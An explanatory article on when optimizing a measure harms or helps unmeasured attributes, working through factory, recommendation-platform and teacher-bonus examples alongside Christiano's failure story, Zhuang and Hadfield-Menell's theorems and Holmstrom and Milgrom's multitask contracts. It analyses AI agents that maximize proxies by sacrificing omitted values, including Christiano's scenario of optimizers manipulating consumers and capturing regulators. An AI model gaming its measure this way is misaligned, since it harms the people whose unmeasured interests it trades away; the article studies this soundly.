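# When optimizing a measure harms or helps what it leaves out: competing and complementary attributes

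## What it means for attributes to compete or to be complements

People usually set goals for workers, firms and AI systems using a measure, such as units produced, quarterly profit or a test score. A measure covers only part of what people care about. A factory manager trying to raise output may wear out the workforce to meet a quota, but may also install better ventilation because sick workers produce less. Whether raising the measure harms or helps what it leaves out depends on how the two are related. The usual word for a helpful relation is "complement", but it has several meanings, some of which lead to opposite predictions.

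### The dispute

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a well-known pessimistic account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. We can learn by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than how good a life is. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal because it can try an enormous number of strategies to improve anything that can be scored quickly.

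In Christiano's story, people try to harness this power by building proxies for what they want, and the proxies work for a while. Firms deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, and people get richer. Eventually the pursuit of profit mostly means "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". People respond with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions until the system grows too complex for human reasoning to correct. The essay has no formal model, so it leaves open which unmeasured things would be lost first and whether some would survive.

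An older argument in corporate finance points the other way. A company cannot go on making money from workers who are too ill to work and customers who have stopped buying. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that a firm needs a single objective because nobody can maximize in more than one dimension at once, and that social welfare is highest when every firm maximizes its total market value, if there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders). The textbook chapter *Resolving the Conflict* quotes his "basic principle of enlightened value maximization", which is that a company cannot maximize its long-term market value if it ignores or mistreats any important constituency. Another chapter, *Is Shareholder Value Maximization the Right Objective?*, applies this principle to unhappy customers,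 unhappy employees and poor products.

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022) report that a growing number of actors embrace this idea as "enlightened shareholder value", the doctrine that corporate leaders should consider stakeholders' interests as they pursue long-term value for shareholders. Jensen wrote about companies, but his reasoning would apply to an AI system told to raise profit, as long as that system also needs workers and customers.

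### Principal, agent and measure

AI researchers have borrowed the terms *principal* and *agent* from economics. The principal is the party whose interests are at stake, and the agent is the party that acts for the principal. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the principal is typically an employer and the agent a worker. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the agent is an AI system and the principal is the user, designer or company it works for.

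An *attribute* is any feature of the world that people care about, such as output, worker health or customer trust. The *measure*, or *proxy*, is the quantity that the agent is rewarded for raising or told to raise. Measured attributes are those it includes, and unmeasured attributes are those it omits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's standard illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. The scores cover basic skills but omit curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well, which critics of the proposal feared teachers would sacrifice.

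### A factory with a budget of 100

Suppose a factory manager has 100 units of money to divide between equipment, k, and workers' health, h. The owner measures only output. To keep the arithmetic simple, let h stand for both the money spent on health and the health it buys. If the manager maximizes output, the amount spent on health depends on how k and h affect output.

In the first case, output depends only on equipment (output = k). Spending on health leaves less money for equipment, so the manager spends nothing on health, and h is 0 and output is 100. This is a simple version of Christiano's story. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much more general version, in which the agent drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level.

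Under an additive rule, output = k + 10√h, the first unit of health adds 10 to output, while a unit of equipment adds only 1. The marginal gain from health is 5/√h, which falls to 1 when h reaches 25. Beyond that point equipment adds more, so the manager chooses h = 25 and k = 75, and output is 75 + 50 = 125. The owner still measures only output, and the workers are better off than under the equipment-only rule.

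Last, take a multiplicative rule, output = k^0.7 × h^0.3. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function, and it has the convenient property that the exponents give the best shares of the budget. The manager spends 70 on equipment and 30 on health. (Output comes to about 54, but the three rules describe different factories, so the levels of output are not comparable.)

With a budget of 100, the additive and multiplicative factories look much alike. They come apart when the budget doubles.

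| Output rule | Best h with a budget of 100 | Best h with a budget of 200 | Is health useful to the measure? | Does equipment raise the gain from health? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| k + 10√h | 25 | 25 | Yes | No |
| k^0.7 × h^0.3 | 30 | 60 | Yes | Yes |

In the additive factory, all of the new money goes into equipment. Spending on health stays at 25, so its share of the budget falls from a quarter to an eighth. In the multiplicative factory, spending on health doubles along with everything else.

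Health is a *useful attribute* in both factories, meaning that more health raises output when equipment is held fixed (a positive first derivative). Health and equipment are *complements in production* only in the multiplicative factory, where each raises the marginal contribution of the other (a positive cross-derivative). If the manager adds equipment and leaves health alone, the gain from one more unit of health stays at 5/√h in the additive factory. In the multiplicative factory, with h at 30, that gain rises from about 0.54 to about 0.88 when equipment goes from 70 to 140. A function is *supermodular* if raising one variable never lowers the gain from raising another. Both output rules meet this definition, the additive one only barely, because its cross-derivative is exactly zero.

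Growth in h along with the budget does not prove that health and equipment are complements in production. If output were 10√k + 10√h, the cross-derivative would be zero, but the manager would still split any budget evenly, and h would go from 50 to 100 when the budget doubled. Health grows in this case only because each extra unit of equipment adds less output than the last, so the manager spends part of the new money on health.

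The other qualification, which bears directly on Jensen's argument, is that usefulness alone does not protect an attribute. If output were k + 0.5h, healthier workers would produce more, but the manager would still spend nothing on their health, because each unit of money adds 1 to output when spent on equipment and only 0.5 when spent on health. The manager will spend money on health only if the first units of it add more to the measure than the best alternative use of the money. Jensen's principle covers "important" constituencies, and on this reading a constituency is important if it passes that test.

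### When output and health compete

Two attributes *compete* when, at the current state, more of one requires less of the other. Whether output and health compete depends on where the factory starts. Suppose the additive factory starts with 10 units of its budget on health. Output is then about 121.6, and moving money into health raises both health and output until h reaches 25. Below that point the factory has *slack*, meaning room to improve one attribute without loss to any other. From h = 25 on, the factory is on the *frontier*, where more health requires less output.

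A manager who inherits 50 units of health spending has the opposite incentive. Output is about 120.7, and moving half of the health spending to equipment raises it to 125. Another unit of health spending would still add about 0.7 to output if equipment stayed the same, but another unit of equipment would add 1. So an attribute can be useful to the measure and compete with it at the same time. An instruction to maximize output helps the workers in one factory and harms them in the other, although both factories use the same technology.

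### Complements in effort and in value

So far the manager has divided money, but when a person divides effort, tasks can be related in a different way. Two tasks are *complements in effort cost* if work on one lowers the marginal cost of work on the other, and *substitutes in effort cost* if it raises it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention workers who both produce output and look after their machines. If running a machine teaches a worker its faults, a bonus for output may also improve maintenance. If both tasks draw on the same limited attention, the bonus is likely to make maintenance worse. Economists call the effect of rewarding one task on performance in unrewarded tasks a *spillover*. Its direction depends on what the work costs the agent, so maintenance could improve even if it added nothing to the output that the employer measures.

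"Complement" can also describe how people value attributes, rather than what the agent can produce or how much effort the work takes. Attributes are *complements in value* when plenty of one does not readily make up for a lack of the other. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. A small loss of significance per paper may be worth accepting for many more papers, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers can compensate. Economists measure how easily one good or input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which runs from 0 (not at all) to infinity (perfectly).

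Complementarity in production tends to protect an unmeasured attribute as the agent's resources grow, because the agent gains more and more from that attribute. Complementarity in value gives no such protection, because people's preferences do not enter the measure. It also makes the loss worse. In the equipment-only factory, the manager sets h to 0 whatever people think of health. The loss is modest if people would readily accept goods in place of health, but disastrous if they would not, and extra output then does little to repair it. So a claim that "health and output are complements" may be reassuring or alarming, depending on which kind of complementarity the speaker means.

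### Correlation in the data

None of these relations is the same as a correlation. Neth distinguishes measures that include some of the attributes people care about from measures that people adopt only because they think the measures correlate with what they care about. The factory example shows why a correlation is weak support for a measure. Suppose two factories follow the equipment-only rule, with budgets of 100 and 200, and their owners customarily spend a fifth of the budget on health. The first factory has health of 20 and output of 80, and the second has health of 40 and output of 160. The more productive factory therefore has the healthier workforce. But if the owners tell their managers to maximize output, health falls to 0 in both.

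The data can also mislead in the other direction. Three factories that follow the additive rule, each with a budget of 100, might spend 36, 49 and 64 on health. Their outputs would be 124, 121 and 116. Health appears to reduce output, although in each factory healthier workers produce more with the same equipment. Output falls across the survey because the factories that spend more on health have less left for equipment.

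### Some health, and the health people would choose

An agent that maximizes output may keep h above zero, as Jensen's principle would predict for an important constituency. That is much better than letting h fall to zero, but h may still not be at the level people would choose.

If people care about output and also value health for its own sake, by an amount equal to 5√h, their total value in the additive factory is k + 15√h. With a budget of 100, this is highest at h ≈ 56, but a manager who maximizes output stops at 25. The loss is fairly small with these numbers. Total value is 150 at the manager's choice, about 156 at the best point, and 100 with no health spending. If people cared more about health for its own sake, the manager would still stop at 25 and the gap would be larger. Jensen's condition about externalities addresses gaps of this kind. If families and public hospitals bear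 part of the cost of illness, that part does not appear in the firm's accounts.

An owner could choose to close the gap by spending 56 on health, which would reduce output to about 119, some 5 percent below the maximum. The argument over Christiano's story is partly about whether such owners last. Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* (2021) questions that story. In the discussion under it, one commenter concedes that firms, governments and people pursue a mix of objectives, but argues that those who pursue easily measured ones are more successful and so come to control a growing share of resources. If that is right, the owner who spends 56 gradually loses share to the owner who spends 25. How fast this happens depends on how closely success follows the measure, which the commenter does not estimate.

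A measure may depend on an attribute that is similar to the one we care about but not the same. Output this year depends on workers being fit for this year's shifts, which is not quite the same as being healthy at seventy. Profit depends on customers buying, and manipulated customers buy as readily as well-served ones. Several of Christiano's examples have this form. In one, police forces need the public to report feeling safe, and they end up producing that feeling by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

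## A model in which every omitted attribute is sacrificed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in only a few lines that an agent sacrifices every omitted attribute. Their proof depends on an assumption about how attributes are related.

### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that the principal cares about. The principal's utility, U(s), goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same. Resources are finite, so the agent can reach a state only if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C can be thought of as the resources that a state uses minus the resources available. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

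The principal wants the agent to maximize U but cannot write U down in full, so the agent gets a measure that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The agent then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the measure is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the agent as a black box and assume nothing else about the path it takes.

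They also assume that C, like U, strictly increases in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses resources and decreasing it frees them.

### The exchange argument

By Theorem 1, if the agent settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute, such as the diversity of content on a platform, were still above its bound. Because C strictly increases in diversity, the agent could lower diversity slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute slightly. The new state would be feasible, and the measure would be higher because it doesn't depend on diversity, so the agent would not have settled. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute.

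The terms of the swap don't matter. Giving up a great deal of diversity for a few more clicks still raises the measure.

The final state can be the best possible one for the principal even when the agent sacrifices the omitted attribute completely. Neth gives an example with two attributes, where x + y can be at most 5, utility is x + 2y and the measure is y alone. Each unit of x that the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility. If neither attribute can go below 0, the agent ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where utility is highest.

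### A platform that recommends content

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a platform that ranks content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. This limit represents the user's limited attention and the space on the screen. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last.

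The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The platform starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. As the agent optimizes, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that utility eventually falls whichever pair of attributes the designers choose to measure.

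For example, suppose the platform starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and with diversity and well-being at 7. Their squares add up to 100, and U is 16. The best state has all four attributes at 5, with U = 20. The agent now raises the two measured attributes together and lowers the other two together, with a lower bound of 0.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measure | U |
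|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would be very pleased with the first half of this process. Most of the fall in utility below its starting level comes at the very end, when the measure gains about 1 percent and utility drops by about 12 percent. Whether utility ends up lower also depends on where the platform starts. A badly run platform that began at 1, 1, 5 and 5, with unused resources and U = 12, would end up better off, at U = 14.1.

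### When the loss has no limit

In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach 0. Theorem 2 concerns what happens when omitted attributes can fall much further. (The platform is a poor illustration of it, because the square of −3 is as large as the square of 3. Pushing diversity below 0 would use resources instead of freeing them, so C increases in each attribute only above 0.)

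The theorem requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are at least as good as u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for incomplete measures to be arbitrarily costly, meaning that for every u, optimizing any incomplete measure eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

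The proof uses the exchange argument again. Compactness guarantees that the set of states at least as good as u contains one with the highest measure. But from that state the agent can lower an omitted attribute to raise a measured one, which gives a higher measure than any state in the set. An agent that keeps raising the measure must therefore leave the set and reach a state worse than u.

Another of Neth's examples shows how the lower bound affects the outcome. The two attributes are happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has both attributes at about 3.3, with utility of about 6.6. An agent that optimizes happiness alone ends with utility of about 4.25 if beauty cannot go below 0, about −0.7 if beauty can fall to −5, and about −5.7 if it can fall to −10. Lowering the bound from 0 to −10 raises happiness by less than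 0.1.

Neth draws two objections from examples like this. First, Theorem 2 does not show that optimizing a proxy makes things worse in any actual case, because the lower bounds may not be low. An agent that starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 ends with a utility of 4.25, slightly better than the 4 it started with. Second, compactness excludes any utility function with a floor. If we squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 while keeping the ranking of states the same, compactness fails, yet the agent misallocates resources exactly as before.

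Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness that are easier to interpret (Proposition 1). They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from one more unit of it, divided by the resources that unit uses, or (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i). On the platform this is 1/(2s_i), so an attribute at 1 has a sensitivity of 1/2 and an attribute at 7 has a sensitivity of 1/14. The main condition is that sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. This is a form of diminishing returns, so putting more resources into the measured attributes must eventually stop being worthwhile. A more technical condition is that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

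The remaining condition is that U and C are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one attribute. Proposition 1 therefore excludes complements, where more of one attribute makes another easier to produce or more valuable to have.

### A factory that needs healthy workers

Theorems 1 and 2 do not require separability, but they do require C to increase in every attribute, which is enough to guarantee competition. Under this assumption, if a factory can reach some combination of output and health, it can also reach the same output with less health, down to the lower bound, so sick workers can always produce as much as healthy ones. Once the factory has used all its resources, more health always means less output, at every level of health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build this tradeoff into the constraint rather than deriving it.

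Suppose instead that output depends on health, h, and that the factory can produce at most 40 + 12h − h². Up to h = 6, better health adds more output than providing it takes away, and beyond 6 it adds less. Let U be output + 4h, so that people also value health for its own sake.

| Health | Highest output | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 68 |
| 6 | 76 | 100 |
| 8 | 72 | 104 |
| 10 | 60 | 100 |

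An agent that maximizes output chooses h = 6. The measure omits health entirely, and like the agent in Theorem 1, this agent maximizes only the measure. Yet U is 100 out of a possible 104. At h = 0, the choice Theorem 1 would imply, U would be 40.

The proof fails at the step where health is exchanged for output. At h = 6 health is above its lower bound, so we should be able to lower it a little, free some resources and raise output. But lowering h from 6 to 5.9 frees no resources, and the highest possible output falls from 76 to 75.99. The constraint function is C = output − (40 + 12h − h²), and its derivative with respect to h is 2h − 12. This is negative below h = 6, so C decreases in health over exactly the range where more health makes more output possible. Above 6 the derivative is positive and the exchange works as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. An agent that starts at h = 8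 will cut health to 6, which gains 4 units of output and loses health worth 8.

Theorem 2 fails at the same point, although this factory satisfies its compactness condition. Even if the lower bound on health were −1,000, the agent would still stop at 6. So unlimited losses require both the compactness condition and an omitted attribute that the agent can keep reducing for further gain.

As in the additive factory, the shortfall grows with the value people place on health for its own sake. If each unit of health were worth 12 to them instead of 4, the shortfall would be 36 instead of 4.

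### Slack and the frontier

Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, criticized the assumption before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper appeared. One wrote that the "component-wise strict increase assumptions are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader might take the results to be deeper than they are. The reviewer restated Theorem 1 roughly as follows: if moving in one direction always leaves more to gain in the others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. Stated this way, the theorem's conclusion is close to its premise. Another reviewer called it unjustified to assume that U strictly increases in every attribute. This objection is weaker, because the proof of Theorem 1 uses only the measure and C, so the proof would hold whatever the shape of U.

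A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* went further and argued that the model rules out efficiency gains and mutually beneficial deals. If you sleep on the floor every night for no particular reason and are tired and miserable all day, going back to your bed would make you better off in every respect. The commenter thinks the most natural reading of the model doesn't allow such a change.

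This objection makes an important point but is too broad. A state with C(s) below 0 has unused resources, so an agent can raise every attribute at once. Sleeping on the floor could be such a state. The model does exclude a narrower case, in which increasing an omitted attribute makes more of a measured attribute possible. Unused resources alone give the agent no reason to improve anything the measure omits. On the badly run platform, the agent could raise diversity without lowering any other attribute, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

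A defender of the model could reply that mutual gains are finite. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, an agent that tries to raise some attributes without lowering others eventually hits the feasibility constraint. At that point there is no slack left, and trade-offs return. A powerful optimizer would use up the easy gains quickly, so on this view the model describes the eventual outcome, even if it doesn't describe the early stages.

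Suppose the amended factory starts with h = 2 and output of 40, well below the 60 that it could produce. The agent first raises output to 60 without changing health, and then raises both together until it reaches h = 6 and output of 76. Once the slack is gone, trade-offs do return, since raising health further would reduce output. But cutting health would also reduce output, so the agent has no reason to do it. The frontier covers health levels from h = 6 up, and the agent stops at h = 6, where output is highest and health is still far above its lower bound.

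So the reply supports a weaker conclusion than Theorem 1. An agent on the frontier will usually settle at a different point from the one people would choose, and it can make things worse along the way. If the factory starts at its ceiling with health between 6 and 10, the agent's optimization leaves people worse off, though never by more than 4, while they gain if health starts above 10. For health to fall to its lower bound, the trade-off would have to continue all the way down, which would require a different technology, in which output no longer depended on health, and not just a lack of slack.

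### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to avoid the loss. The simpler one is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute at its initial level. If the measure then counts the remaining attributes as U does, any gain in the measure is an equal gain in utility. This guards against competition between attributes, but it gives up the benefits of every other relation and may achieve very little. On the platform that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of resources, so revenue and engagement quality cannot grow and U stays at 16. The restriction gives up more in the amended factory. Freezing health at 2 limits output to 60 and U to 68, whereas an unrestricted agent would have reached 100.

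A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pointed out the further problem that the world changes by itself. If a growing tree's height is not in the measure, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

The other remedy is to update the measure as the agent works. This requires some restriction on the agent, because an unrestricted agent might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, and then the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" agent, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for measured ones. The principal rewards the J attributes that are currently most sensitive and revises the list as the ranking changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps rising as long as the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all equally sensitive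 and the agent does not change the world too fast for the principal to respond.

On our platform, revenue and engagement quality start with a sensitivity of 1/2, compared with 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right measure to start with but should have changed it later. When each attribute reaches 5, all four sensitivities equal 1/10, and the designers get the full 20 if they stop there. Something similar would work in the amended factory, although the proof does not cover it. The owner could ask for output until health reaches 6, then ask for health, and stop at 8.

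The same reviewer objected that the principal can rank sensitivities only by knowing U and C, and a principal who knew U could simply give it to the agent. This is a little harsh, because knowing which attributes matter most at the moment takes less than knowing all of U. But the principal must still be aware of each attribute that might belong on the list and know how much of the others must be given up for it, and people often know least about the attributes they don't measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies, by adjusting the most and least sensitive attributes and freezing the rest, leads to the best possible state, but this requires the assumptions of both.

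### Independence in place of competition

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. The paper models a list of possible outcomes, each with a true reward, and an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score on a proxy. The argument does not assume that attributes compete, and the model includes no attributes or resource constraint.

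They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between two baselines. One is an agent that knows nothing about its environment, which is useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over because its network is untrained. The other is a very capable agent with a random objective, which may rearrange the world in ways that are worthless to people. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to keep performance above the threshold. The bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable, because the proxy then has to rank a long list of fallback outcomes correctly.

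The bound depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose rewards run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, the chance baseline in the formula is 0.01, and a capable agent could bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The bound is then only about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive numbers by supposing that specifying one complete outcome could take terabytes and that the fallback list could contain millions or billions of outcomes.

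The theorem assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of the reward of every other, and that rewards are independent of what the agent can attain. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption as a limitation and relax it in a second theorem, where outcomes in the same group share a reward and learning about one reveals the reward of the whole group. Both theorems keep the second assumption, which is the one that matters for complements. In the amended factory, the measure would be most misleading for an outcome with high output and very sick workers, but that outcome is impossible. What the agent can attain is therefore related to what people value, which the second assumption rules out.

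Independence is a different assumption from competition and leads to a different kind of failure. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows this in a simpler setting, where the measure is a plan's true value plus an independent error. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values, selecting very hard for a high measure yields plans that are, on average, no better than random ones, but never worse. They can be worse only if value and error are related. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that in practice they will be, for instance because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate.

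*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. Its definitions cover the whole range of results as the agent increases the measure, from the goal rising to its maximum to the goal falling to its minimum.

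## Effort that is shared between rewarded and unrewarded tasks

The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model always raises its measure as far as it can. An employer can choose how strongly to reward a measure, or not to reward it at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best strength of reward when the employer can measure one task but not another. This depends largely on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements in effort cost.

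### A bonus for one task out of two

In the standard illustration, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t1, and higher-order thinking, t2. The test score is x = t1 + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The school pays the teacher αx + β, where β is a salary and α is the bonus per point scored.

The teaching is worth B(t1, t2) to the school and costs the teacher C(t1, t2), which covers time and tiredness minus any enjoyment. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so B1 is the school's gain from a little more t1, and C2 is the teacher's cost of a little more t2. C12 is how much work on one task changes the marginal cost of the other. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes in effort cost and negative when they are complements.

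The bonus depends partly on luck, which a risk-averse teacher dislikes. This costs the teacher ½rα²σ², where r measures risk aversion. The salary only moves money between the school and the teacher, so the best α is the one that maximizes their joint surplus:

B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½rα²σ²

The teacher works on each task until the marginal cost of effort equals the marginal pay, so C1 = α and C2 = 0. Suppose the school raises α enough to get one more unit of t1. To keep C2 at 0, the teacher changes t2 by −C12/C22. Substituting this into C1 = α shows that α must rise by C11 − C12²/C22.

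The school gains B1 from the extra unit and loses B2·C12/C22 through the change in t2 (a gain if C12 is negative). The extra effort costs the teacher α, and the extra risk costs rσ²α(C11 − C12²/C22). At the best α the gains equal the costs, which gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's equation 7:

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

(Some scanned copies of the paper have lost the square on C12, which changes the results.)

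For example, suppose that C11, C22, B1, B2 and rσ² all equal 1 and that the teacher enjoys doing some of each task, with C = ½t1² + ½t2² + C12·t1·t2 − t1 − t2.

| C12 | Relation in effort cost | Best α | t1 without and with the bonus | t2 without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Substitutes | 0.29 | 0.67, 1.05 | 0.67, 0.48 |
| 0 | Independent | 0.50 | 1.00, 1.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| −0.5 | Complements | 0.86 | 2.00, 3.14 | 2.00, 2.57 |

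When the tasks are complements, the school should pay a larger bonus, and higher-order thinking improves although nobody measures it. When they are substitutes, higher-order thinking suffers even at the best bonus, but the school accepts this because basic skills gain more. A larger bonus can easily do harm. If the school paid the teacher the full value of basic skills, α = 1, the teacher would abandon higher-order thinking and the joint surplus would be 1.5, compared with 2.0 with no bonus and about 2.1 with the best bonus.

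### What the school values and what the test picks up

The formula has no B12 term, so complementarity in value affects the bonus through B1 and B2. If basic skills are of little use to pupils who cannot think for themselves, B2 is high whenever t2 is low, which makes the best bonus smaller. With B2 = 3 and C12 = 0.5, α is −0.29, so the school would want to fine the teacher for good scores. A teacher who can lower scores without personal sacrifice would then do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best bonus for a desirable task can then be zero, even if the employer can measure that task perfectly.

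The test score in this example does not depend on t2. If teaching pupils to think also raised their scores, higher-order thinking would be a useful attribute in the sense of the factory example. Suppose the score is t1 + k·t2 + ε, so that the bonus pays kα for each unit of t2. Solving the teacher's two conditions again shows that a larger bonus raises t2 if k is greater than C12/C11. With C12 = 0.5, this requires a unit of higher-order thinking to add more than half as much to the score as a unit of basic skills. If it adds less than half as much, a larger bonus reduces t2 even though higher-order thinking raises the score.

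### Why the agent needs a motive of its own

C2 can equal 0 at a positive t2 only if the teacher would do some of this work without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom state this important assumption in a footnote. Earlier models usually assumed that an agent does nothing without incentive pay, which was harmless in models with one task because the amount of unpaid work did not affect the best contract.

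With two tasks, the case for weak incentives is that they protect unrewarded work the agent already does willingly. If the teacher disliked every minute of higher-order teaching, and the tasks were substitutes, t2 would be 0 with or without a bonus. The bonus would then have no higher-order teaching to crowd out, and the best rate would be B1/(1 + rσ²C11), or 0.5 instead of 0.29.

### When a fixed wage is best

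Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study an extreme case, in which the tasks are perfect substitutes and how burdensome the agent finds the work depends only on the total time, t1 + t2. The agent works willingly up to some limit, t̄, where a little more work adds no burden. Since an hour is equally burdensome on either task, an agent who earns a bonus on only one of them spends every hour on it. To get both tasks done, the employer must reward them equally, so if it cannot reward t2, it must not reward t1 either.

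Their Proposition 1 applies this to a contractor remodeling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without at least some of these. The best contract is a fixed payment, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

For example, suppose the contractor will happily work for 10 days, and the job's value is the number of days spent on one task multiplied by the number spent on the other. Under a fixed payment, the contractor doesn't mind how the days are divided, so the homeowner can ask for 5 on each task and get a value of 25. If the homeowner offers any bonus for timeliness, the contractor puts all the effort into timeliness and the value is 0. A penalty for timeliness fails too, because the contractor then neglects it and also works less.

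A contractor with a bonus leaves the omitted attribute at its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent does. The homeowner can avoid this only because a contractor without a bonus still works and is willing to follow instructions.

The best bonus is exactly zero only if the tasks are perfect substitutes. If they compete less strongly, it is small but positive, as in the teacher's case. But the sudden loss of effort may be more general. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) analyze cases such as a manager who oversees several projects, and allow the tasks to be either complements or substitutes. They find that the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in circumstances can make the agent's effort collapse. They also find that effort is too concentrated across tasks, which adds to the inefficiency.

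Holmstrom and Milgrom use Proposition 1 to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom include clauses that reward timely completion, although delays are common and very disruptive. These clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the clauses may also be rare in remodeling because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify them. Prendergast (1999) predicts more broadly from this line of work that employers will rarely use explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort. Field studies of performance pay in schools and factories test the model more directly.

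### Who owns the machine

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 2, a worker uses a machine and also looks after it. The employer can measure output but not changes in the machine's value. If the employer owns the machine, any bonus for output leads the worker to neglect upkeep. A fixed wage is then best, provided that the effort the worker gives willingly, divided between both tasks, is worth at least as much as the best result from either task alone.

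An independent contractor who owns the machine has a financial reason to look after it, even though its condition is unmeasured and its care still competes with output for effort. A contractor who was paid nothing for output would be too careful with the machine, so strong incentives for output are now best. But the contractor also bears the risk that the machine loses value. Employment is therefore better if the worker is sufficiently risk-averse, or if the machine's value and the output measure are noisy enough.

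Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence consistent with this. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time. Franchisees ran the rest and paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. In the electronic components industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Proposition 2 predicts this if salespeople also build customer goodwill, which nobody can measure. But Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a second explanation for the electronics evidence, so it does not isolate the effect of ownership.

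### Changing the job instead of the pay

The second explanation is that employers can more easily stop their own staff from doing other things, such as selling a competitor's products. When tasks compete for effort, an employer can encourage one by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside activities most when they cannot reward the main job well.

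Suppose an hour of work is worth 10 to the employer, and t hours of personal business are worth 20√t to the worker. The worker does personal business until another hour of it is worth less than the pay for an hour's work. At a pay rate of 4, the worker spends 6.25 hours on personal business. That time is worth 50 to the worker but would be worth 62.5 to the employer if spent on work, so it makes sense to ban personal business. At a pay rate of 8, the worker spends only about 1.6 hours on it. That time is worth 25 to the worker and would be worth about 16 to the employer, so the employer should allow it. This is why a salesperson on commission may have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary.

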